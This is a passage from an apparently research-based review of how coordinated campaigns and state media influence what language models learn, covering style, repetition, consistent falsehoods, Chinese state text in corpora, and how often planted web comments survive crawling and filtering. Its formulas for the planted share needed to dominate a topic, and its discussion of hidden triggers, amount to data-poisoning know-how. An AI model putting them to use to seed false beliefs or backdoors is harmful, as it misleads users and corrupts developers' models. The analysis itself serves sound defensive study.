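Real text gives other clues, such as style and spelling. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, one told in five texts in one style and the other in five texts in another style. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on both, they checked which version the model gave the higher probability. With no preference, each style would win half the time. Newspaper style won 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% with social media, and correct spelling won 59.5% against poor spelling. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

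Style affects which of two conflicting texts a model adopts, but Llama 2 still adopted the social media version in about four comparisons out of ten. The rate at which the newspaper version prevailed also varied by type of fact, from 77.6% for birth dates to 52.5% for employers. Li and colleagues always used equal amounts of text in the two styles, so their results don't show how many casual posts it would take to cancel out a newspaper article. A preference for newspaper style also wouldn't do much against the Pravda network, which reposts news articles.

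### Copies that look like agreement

If ten reporters confirm an event separately, their articles are much better evidence than one article copied to ten websites. Training doesn't distinguish copies from independent reports, because each copy left in the corpus leads to another adjustment in the same direction. Models tend to recall a fact better when it appears more often in the training data, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this across languages too. This doesn't test whether training treats copies like independent reports, because facts that appear often usually have many independent sources too.

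In a second experiment, Li and colleagues began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper from either group A or group B. For some of the people described, they added biographies with no source, most of which agreed with group A. For others, the model saw only one biography from each group, and it also favoured group A's version for these people. When the added biographies agreed equally often with both groups, the model had no preference. It could also learn to judge a source's reliability from a subtler sign, whether the newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

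The additional biographies were all generated from templates, so their agreement was no more independent than that of copied articles, but it still made group A more credible to the model. The same method removed the preference for newspaper style when newspapers and novels had equal support, and reversed it when nine in ten of the supporting texts agreed with the novels. A campaign that supplies most of the text on some questions might therefore gain credibility on others, although Li and colleagues showed this only in fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could learn to trust falsehoods with "consistent-seeming support from prevalent data", such as conspiracy theories.

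Repetition also makes text count for more when a chatbot retrieves it while writing. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to a different source. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

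Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was for the same source that their answers favored, but stronger. A chatbot's stated preference for a news outlet therefore probably overstates how much the outlet's name affects its answers.

The usual reply is that copies lose value, and they do. In the experiment with brand names, for instance, the shift stopped growing once the model had seen each of 40 short exchanges many times. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) was an early attempt to describe the effect of repetition with a predictable curve. Newer work starts from the Chinchilla formula for a model's prediction error:

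L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this formula N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted the constants to models that saw each text once. It then used the formula to predict the error of models that saw the same texts repeatedly, counting every repeat as new text. The real error was higher than predicted, and the gap grew faster than the number of repeats. The gap was also larger for bigger models and for smaller amounts of unique text. The models still learned something from the repeats, but overfitting did more harm as the repeats increased. Overfitting means that a model fits the exact wording of its training text and becomes worse at predicting other text.

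These runs repeated the whole training set, so they don't show how quickly copies of one planted article lose their effect in a corpus of other text. They also measured general prediction error, not belief in a claim. But diminishing returns mean that the number of pages in a copying network overstates its influence, even before deduplication removes any.

### Scattered mistakes and shared falsehoods

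A model can be more accurate than any of the sources it learns from. *Transcendence* (2024) tested this idea with chess and reading comprehension, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it with facts. The 2025 study fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on 10 million paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about an invented world. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right and made random mistakes about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

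This works because the wrong sources disagree with each other. Suppose 20 of 100 sources give the correct answer and the other 80 are split evenly among 40 wrong answers. Most of the sources are wrong, but the correct answer is still ten times as common as any single wrong one. A model that always picks its most likely answer gets the question right. If it instead picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it is right only about as often as its sources, as Abreu and colleagues also found.

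A campaign doesn't scatter in this way if all its pages give the same false answer. Suppose that n other pages discuss a question, a fraction c of them are correct, and their mistakes are spread thinly over many answers. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, the false answer becomes the likeliest once the campaign has more than c·n pages. The planted share of the text on the topic is then

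c / (1 + c)

| Accurate share of the other pages | Planted topic share needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

A coordinated campaign can get a model to repeat its claim with a minority of the text on a topic if honest sources are often wrong, but it needs about half the text if they are nearly always right. It needs less if some honest sources mistakenly make the same claim. It needs more if it spreads several incompatible stories about an event, because its pages then support different claims.

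Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, so their mistakes don't always cancel out. A model can still do better than its sources if those who know most about a subject also write most about it. For two sources, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can't do better than both without this link between knowledge and output. Flooding the web with false articles breaks the link, since the least reliable source on a question may then write the most.

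Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested more directly whether a model is more likely to adopt a falsehood that is consistent. In the main experiment, small models learned from 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were either random or produced by a single false rule. Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce and compared the total with the probability of the correct one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

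In the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent rule. The second figure was below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with 56.6% and 49.3% at the largest size. The consistent false rule therefore did about as well as the truth, while random errors did worse.

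Besides the nine-point handicap, scattered errors also split their probability among themselves. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems correctly after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the consistent rule. When Krestnikov raised the number of random errors to four for every correct solution, the correct one still kept 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the text, which left the four wrong solutions at most 16% each on average. With the consistent rule in a similar corpus, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

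Consistent errors gave the same result in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of real and altered text favoured the real version only 46–49% of the time.

One exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. In that case the correct solution got 55.6%, and Krestnikov doesn't know why. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed the preference for correct answers to their being easier to compress, but withdrew that explanation when further controls didn't support it. The evidence for this premise comes from one researcher's preprint and is mostly about arithmetic, so it needs replication.

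### Junk text and the room for facts

The main evidence on junk comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of information the models stored. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, and those that saw it 100 times stored about one. They then added seven tokens of junk for every useful token. The junk was also biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in the training text.

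With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the amount the models stored by a factor of 20. More exposures made up for much of this. At 300 exposures the models stored a third as much as models that had seen each fact 100 times without junk, and at 1,000 exposures they stored about three quarters as much. The junk mainly slowed the learning of useful facts. It can't have filled the models' memory, because they learned almost nothing from it. Gu and colleagues found something similar when they mixed biographies with web text. As the biographies' share fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster.

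Repetitive junk did not cause this harm. When the additional text covered only about 1,000 people, whose details came up repeatedly, the models learned the useful facts as well as they had without it. A network that repeats a small set of claims seems closer to this case than to the first, so the repetition that helps teach those claims also makes them less likely to crowd out other facts.

Junk also made up a far larger share of the training data in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, 87.5%, than a single campaign is likely to reach. If the Pravda network's three million articles a year averaged 1,000 tokens, they would make up 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The web may well contain enough random, useless information to slow a model's learning, but one campaign can add very little to it. If the model did learn rare facts more slowly, it would also learn the campaign's own claims more slowly,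 unless the campaign repeated them often.

Labeling good sources reduced the damage. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before a Wikipedia article. At 100 exposures, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 there was no loss. The models learned the token's value only during training.

But all the people in the biographies were invented, so the useful biographies were no truer than the junk. The only difference was that their facts recurred. A site that keeps repeating the same falsehoods could therefore benefit from a label that appears on recurring facts. Experiments on real web text don't settle this. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses in their data needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion, while labels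 for quality or topic brought no speed-up. Those tests measured general performance rather than resistance to false claims.

### Lower ability and false beliefs are different effects

Low-quality text can make a model worse at reasoning, and it can also make the model more likely to assert a particular claim. Either effect can occur without the other, though discussions of low-quality data often treat them as one problem.

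Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured the first effect in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They continued pretraining four finished models on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts, then gave them a short round of instruction training. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, very popular posts, as opposed to long posts that nobody had liked or shared. The second covered posts that GPT-4o-mini classified as having poor content, such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait.

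With the first definition, Llama 3 8B scored 72.1% on school science questions after training on no junk and 57.2% after training on junk alone. Its most common fault was skipping steps in its reasoning. Further training on clean text repaired only part of the damage. Junk defined by poor content did less harm. The score didn't drop when junk made up 80% of the posts (77.6%, compared with 76.6% for no junk), but it fell to 67.7% when junk made up all of them.

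Xing and colleagues did not test whether the models believed what the posts claimed. The damage came more from short, popular posts than from conspiracy theories, which suggests that form mattered more than content. Their experiment is therefore not evidence that bad text spreads false beliefs.

In the experiment with false medical claims, harmful answers became more common, but benchmark scores stayed the same. A developer who checks only general ability would miss such a change. Churina and colleagues' narrow training produced both effects.

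### When quantity beats quality

These findings suggest a rough rule for a question that other pages also discuss. Let k be the number of planted pages in the corpus that give the same false answer, m the number of accurate pages, and w the average weight of an accurate page relative to a planted one. The weight includes any extra training on good sources and any preference the model has for their style or origin. The false answer becomes the likeliest when

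k > w · m

The rule ignores the order of the texts and what the model has already learned from related facts. It also counts all planted pages equally, although copies add less, so k should be lower than the raw page count. But the rule fits the available results reasonably well. When Churina and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of true and false texts, the raw scores slightly favoured the false answers. In Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent falsehood was ahead in most pairs once it made up 60% of the text.

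Planting many pages is therefore most likely to work on a question with few accurate pages, especially if the sources that developers favour don't cover it. With 100 accurate pages and a weight of three, a campaign would need just over 300 planted pages in the corpus. A model may have to see an undisputed fact about that many times before learning it, so a much smaller campaign could fail even if there were no accurate pages. With 100,000 accurate pages and the same weight, a campaign would need more than 300,000 planted pages, all giving the same false answer.

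## Topics and languages where one side supplies much of the text

How much text a campaign needs in order to dominate a question depends on how much other people have written about it. In the earlier example of 1,000 planted documents in a corpus of a billion, the planted text was half of all the text on its topic because other people had written only 1,000 documents about it. To reach a topic share of s against m other pages, a campaign needs

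k = m · s / (1 − s)

pages. That is a third of m for a share of 25%, and as many as m for a share of 50%. The volume needed is therefore small wherever m is small, as it is for obscure subjects and for languages with little text online. A government can also make m small by removing what others write.

Some governments have published heavily on certain subjects for decades, so their output is a natural test of what happens when one side supplies much of the text on a topic. The fullest study is *State media control influences large language models*, by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026). It combines six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries.

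### State text in a Chinese training corpus

In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, built from Common Crawl. They started from two collections that they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 423,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that appear to follow a script from the central government. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

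The researchers compared both collections with all 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. They measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical text) and counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above that cut-off. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state text. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, up to 15 times the overall rate. Pages about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate.

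These percentages could overstate or understate the state's share of the text on a topic. Most matched pages contain only a passage of state wording, often alongside other items, so a 24% match rate doesn't mean state writers supplied 24% of the words. But the two collections hold only part of what the state publishes, and match rates were higher when Waight and colleagues used 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, together with transcripts of the main television news.

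Not all of the other 76% of pages contradict the state. Many probably mention a leader in passing or repeat the official view in different words. A model's answer depends on how much text gives a rival account, which the study didn't measure.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio counts copied wording on any site but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1.

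Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches include a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think that crawlers pick up newspapers that had to print a script, but that official phrases more often reach the corpus because people and organisations all over the Chinese internet reuse them. These partial copies remained in CulturaX even after it was cleaned and deduplicated.

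In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on such text, since the developers don't publish their training data. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state text from other Chinese web pages, and a similar number typical of the other pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and counted near-exact completions. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. With a stricter definition of "near-exact", the rates were roughly half as high.

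In a sample of CulturaX, 6% of the state phrases' openings had only one observed continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings, so the state phrases weren't simply easier to guess. But the researchers deliberately chose common, distinctive phrases, so the completion rates don't show how much state media a model could recite overall. Completing a slogan, or the RT article in DFRLab's audit, is also different from agreeing with it.

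### Adding state text to a model

The third study is the only one of the six that changed what a model was trained on. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, in three separate versions. Each version got a different set of Chinese texts:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from the state-controlled press that showed no sign of a script, with a similar mix of topics, years and lengths;
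- random CulturaX pages of similar length, without any that resembled the state-coordinated text.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 passages of up to 512 tokens and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy the same short post-training, mostly in English, and then asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the answer from the model trained on it about half the time.

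After 6,400 scripted passages, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This was the first measurement, so the answers must have begun to shift after fewer passages, but the experiment can't show how many. The remaining 57,600 passages could raise the rate by only about 20 percentage points, to the maximum of 100%.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much an answer changed, since a slight but consistent change of tone could win 80% of comparisons. But some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on all the scripted passages said no and called China's socialist system a form of democracy.

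All three sets of text made the answers more favourable, so scripted news can't account for the whole rise. Some of it comes from training on almost any Chinese text. The difference between the effect of the scripted articles and that of the CulturaX pages is what scripted news adds.

The gap between the two sets of newspaper articles measures something narrower, mostly the effect of the scripting itself, because both sets come from the state-controlled press and cover similar topics in the same years. It leaves out the effect of anything the two sets share, such as the absence of subjects that no Chinese newspaper may raise, so it probably understates the effect of state control as a whole. The articles were also matched only loosely, on topics as broad as business and finance.

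The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. The effect in English was smaller. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect of all three sets weakened. A company that post-trains its model in many languages might therefore remove more of the shift than this experiment did.

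Other conditions also favoured a large effect. The new text came at the end of training, when a model is most easily influenced, and Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text to contradict it. Churina and colleagues mixed true and false texts in *Layer of Truth*, but this experiment did not mix scripted news with critical Chinese articles. It therefore shows how a model responds to more state text when almost nothing in the added material opposes it. We do not know how the response would change at a topic share of 5% or 24%.

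### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state text in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by having nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions. Its main result is the figure of about 75% mentioned near the start. On questions unrelated to China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

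Waight and colleagues then used language models to judge answers to more questions from more models. Answers about China were more favourable in Chinese in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Questions about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from a press that treats both countries gently.

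The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics, and that nearly half of those prompts asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay. A slant in the answers can therefore reach people who never asked for the chatbot's view of the government.

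### Thirty-seven countries and newer models

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's media would supply much of the news text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

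In countries where the press is less free, the models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than their answers in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. Ten of the 37 countries, including India, Türkiye and Vietnam, fall into the press freedom index's two lowest categories, so the evidence about heavily controlled media comes from fairly few countries.

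The result is also only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may differ from the others in wealth, political culture and how much text their languages have online, and any of these could affect a model's answers. Several checks make coincidence less likely. The pattern held with five other measures of media freedom and censorship. It mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, though not for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese. It generally disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country where people speak the language. These checks still can't show how the models would have answered if the same countries had had a free press.

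These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author of the study, has since summarised a repeat on newer models, which has not been peer reviewed. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

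The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases, but they completed more of the ordinary web phrases too, and larger models memorise more of everything. The increase therefore isn't good evidence that the influence of state media has grown. Comparing a model's answers in two languages also can't reveal a slant that is the same in each. For example, Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages.

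### Languages with little text of their own

On the enormous Chinese web, state text makes up a large share of only some topics. In languages with less text online, it can be a noticeable share of all the text. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two open training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for pages from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. Their collection, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are later captures of the same web addresses, which a model would still see again in training.

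They used State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much governments control each outlet, to separate controlled outlets from editorially independent ones such as the BBC. The table gives some of their results for FineWeb-2, which excludes English. The state-media page counts are calculated from the other columns.

| Language | All pages | State-media share | State-media pages | Part of these from controlled outlets |
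|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 30,000 | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 20,000 | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 160,000 | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 40,000 | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 3.3 million | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 3.2 million | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 7 million | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 1.3 million | 74.8% |

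The 30,000 Uyghur pages make up more than a sixth of the corpus's Uyghur text, but they equal less than 0.001% of the number of pages in its eleven largest languages. A state would need about 150 million pages, 5,000 times as many, to reach the same share in Russian.

A high share of state media doesn't always mean a high share for one side. The Hausa pages come almost entirely from independent public broadcasters. For Uyghur, outlets that State Media Monitor classes as controlled supply about 10% of all pages, and unrated outlets supply the other 7% or so. The database also lists the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur and is critical of Beijing, so the 17.8% may include pages from governments that contradict each other.

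For Chinese, Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, mostly because the two studies counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted state wording wherever it appeared. Only 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, although the corpora and lists of sites differ, so the close agreement is partly luck. If other websites copy official text in Uyghur or Turkmen as they do in Chinese, the table understates the amount of official text in those languages.

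The English-language corpus contained about 216,000 articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics connected with Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the facts that Li and colleagues extracted from the two countries' articles. These percentages don't measure Russia's share of all English text on those topics, because they leave out other English-language sources, including independent news organisations and Wikipedia. State media of every kind made up only 0.2–0.6% of English pages. In Russian and Ukrainian, the two sides' coverage was much more balanced.

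Li and colleagues measured how common state media are but didn't train any models on them. They did test retrieval, with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. All four models' answers varied more between languages when the models could read only articles from the country associated with the question's language than when they could read articles from every country that claims the territory. An answer can therefore depend on whether retrieval supplies one side or several, a problem that data voids also cause in live search.

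Supplying a large share of the text in a small language doesn't guarantee much influence on what a model learns in training. The 30,000 Uyghur pages cover every subject, so a particular claim may appear in only a handful of them. That could be too few for a model to learn it, since even undisputed facts seem to need dozens or hundreds of appearances.

Text in larger languages also affects what models say in smaller ones. As a side test, Waight and colleagues asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age children should get various vaccines. Where a country's official schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age in roughly half to two-thirds of their answers. They gave the local age more often when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. Official text in a country's own language therefore seemed to influence the answers, but the models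 often gave the American age even where the health ministry had little local competition.

### Culture, censorship and translation

Apart from the training experiment, the evidence that state media shape models' answers is indirect. Chinese and English answers could differ for other reasons.

The most obvious alternative explanation is culture. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, and a model would learn that even without any propaganda in its training data. Ordinary national pride doesn't fit the results from 37 countries very well, because it should also make answers in Norwegian more favorable to Norway, and the freest countries showed no such tendency. But countries with low press freedom could also have more deferential political cultures. Culture is hard even to define as a separate cause, because decades of state media also affect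 what private citizens write. The best evidence that state text has an effect of its own is that scripted articles shifted Llama 2's answers more than similar unscripted ones did.

Censorship could produce the same difference between languages even if no state article entered a corpus. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages with the state's account of an event and 4,000 that contradict it, which gives the state a topic share of 20%. To reach 50%, the state can publish 3,000 more pages or delete 3,000 of the opposing ones. To reach 90%, it would have to publish 35,000 more or delete about 3,900. Once one side has a large share, removing an opposing page raises that share far more than adding a new page does. In the rule k > w · m, publishing raises k and censorship lowers m.

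The comparisons between languages can't separate the effect of publishing state text from the effect of censoring critical text. A government that controls the press usually does both, and the models' answers reflect the combined result. In the training experiment, Waight and colleagues added state text but didn't test the effect of removing critical text. They reasonably describe publishing and censorship as twin powers of the state, but their results don't show how much each contributes.

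Opposing text can also disappear without a censor, which raises the other side's share even if it publishes no more than before. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 under current labels, or from 33% to 82% under the 2022 labels. The last jump, from late 2024, came mainly from independent publishers blocking crawlers from copying their sites, while the controlled outlets hardly increased their output. State media make up so little of English text that this may not have changed what models learn in English.

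Translation may also have affected the comparisons between languages. Judges always read both answers in one language, so one of the two was a machine translation, which might have softened or sharpened its tone. Waight and colleagues therefore showed human judges some pairs in each language and showed model judges every pair in both. In the study of 37 countries, the language the judge read made little difference to the results for OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's models, the pattern was weaker when the judge read both answers in the national language, so translation may explain part of their result. Translating the questions could matter too, because a word such as "autocrat" may sound more negative in some languages than in others.

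Post-training is another possible cause. If developers do most of it in English, a model's English answers will have moved further from what it learned in pretraining than its answers in other languages. The Llama 2 experiment gives this some support, since post-training in Chinese weakened the effect of the added text. The state's text would still be the source of the slant, but the size of the gap between languages would depend partly on how unevenly the developer had post-trained the model across them.

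Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. Their evidence for China is fairly convincing, because they found the text in a corpus, found traces of it in commercial models and showed that similar text can change an open model's answers. For the other 37 countries, their only evidence is a correlation between the models' answers and press freedom.

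### What this says about a short covert campaign

The Chinese case shows that one institution's wording can enter training data on a large scale without anyone planning it, and that models trained on the open web then give answers consistent with that institution's influence. A covert campaign would aim for the same result but lack most of the conditions that produced it.

Chinese newspapers had to print the scripts, and thousands of unrelated websites then reused the phrases, which is why so few of the matches came from the state's own sites. The government could also remove competing text, and it did all this for years, so its wording built up in successive web crawls. A network of new websites can't make anyone print or repeat its articles, and it can't delete its critics' pages. If it writes in English, it also competes with publishers worldwide.

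The covert Pravda network's estimated three million articles a year are not directly comparable to the 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched state text, although the numbers are close. The Pravda figure counts what the network publishes, while the Chinese figure counts what was left after crawling, cleaning and deduplication. The Chinese documents were also concentrated in one language and on a few political subjects.

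Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will have the most influence if it produces a critical mass of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little training text and is spoken mainly in one country. A covert campaign can easily repeat the same wording. It comes closest to meeting the other conditions when it targets a narrow subject in a small language, although the vaccine test suggests that models may still draw on English text when answering in such a language. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much text makes a critical mass, and none of the six studies varied the amount of state text within a realistic corpus.

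The training experiment used a few million tokens, which a short campaign could produce. But the model saw them right before post-training, and a campaign can't arrange that for a commercial model. The experiment also measured how favourable the answers were to a government. That is easier to change than what a model says about a specific event, because thousands of articles on different events can all push the tone in the same direction, while only articles that mention the event can support a false claim about it.

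Every commercial model in the study had probably already trained on some Chinese state text, and no versions trained without it exist for comparison. So nobody can say how much less text would have had the same effect, even for a state that has published for decades.

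## How much of what a campaign publishes reaches the training data

A real campaign, unlike the training experiments, has to get its text past crawlers and filters it doesn't control. Researchers have measured this process from start to finish only for comments on other people's websites, where about one attempt in 750 leaves planted text in the corpus. Nobody has measured the full process for a campaign's own websites, though Common Crawl had saved perhaps 3% of the Pravda network's English articles by late 2025. It is unclear how many of those any developer used.

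### One comment in 750

Graf and colleagues call their estimate of the inclusion probability HALFLIFE. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, which were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Then they ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software used for Dolma 3. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had one passed all the filters. The inclusion probability is the product:

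0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is too small to matter for an estimate this rough.

At a success rate of 0.13%, a campaign has to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough to plant a hidden trigger. The table shows what happens to those pages at each stage.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
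|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| The extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The 190,000 "attempts" are pages tried, most of which have no comments. The total number of comments that would appear is closer to 6,500.

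Real operations plan on a similar scale. The Ukrainian news site iPress, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. One project aimed at Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, with monthly edits meant to "teach" six AI platforms. Those would be the company's own pages, so the rates for comments don't apply.

The figure of 250 documents may also be too low for comments, which are much shorter. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, and the planted documents in the trigger experiments were more than 30 times as long. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, a campaign would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the 420,000 tokens of the original experiment, and would have to try more than six million pages to get them there. For a plain brand preference, the effect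 on base models levelled off at a few million planted tokens. Getting 2.6 million tokens into the corpus through comments would mean trying nearly 40 million pages.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3. But to reach that level, a campaign would have to comment on every page that has comments, about 70 million of the two billion pages in a release. The comparison also counts a page with one planted comment of under 40 words the same as a Wikipedia article.

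### What each filter judges

The rule-based filters check a page's address, length, amount of repetition, word length and proportion of symbols. The English filter keeps a page only if a small language-identification model gives it a probability of more than 65% of being English and the page contains at least two very common English words. The quality filter scores the page with another small model, and the minimum score depends on the page's topic.

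All three filters evaluate the page as a whole. A planted comment is a small part of most pages, so whether it gets through depends mostly on the surrounding text. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Rewording the comments didn't significantly improve the pass rate either. But when a network runs its own websites, the filters evaluate the campaign's text and web address directly.

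Deduplication made no difference to the result. Graf and colleagues don't say why, but their program compared whole documents, and two pages with the same comment usually differ in everything else. The Pravda network, which copies entire articles, should lose more text at this step. The amount depends on which pages a developer compares. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that the crawler saves again a month later counts as new. Deduplication across all crawls would have cut Li and colleagues' collection of state-media articles from 118 million to 58 million.

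The inclusion probability can easily change by a factor of ten depending on the quality filter. If that filter kept 5% of the pages that reach it instead of 47%, the probability would fall to 0.014%, and a campaign would have to publish about 1.8 million pages to get 250 into the training data. Language matters too, because nearly 60% of the pages that reach the English filter fail it. If a campaign published only English pages, and they passed every other stage at the same rate as other pages, the probability would be about 0.33%. For text in any other language it would be close to zero, since this pipeline builds an English corpus. Developers of multilingual models use other filters, which Graf and colleagues didn't test.

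### Why the real figure could be lower

Graf and colleagues posted comments only on local copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, because planting them on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The copies used default settings, which accept anonymous comments. Real sites often add spam filters or hold comments for approval, so the share of pages that would publish a planted comment is probably lower than the figure of 3.4%.

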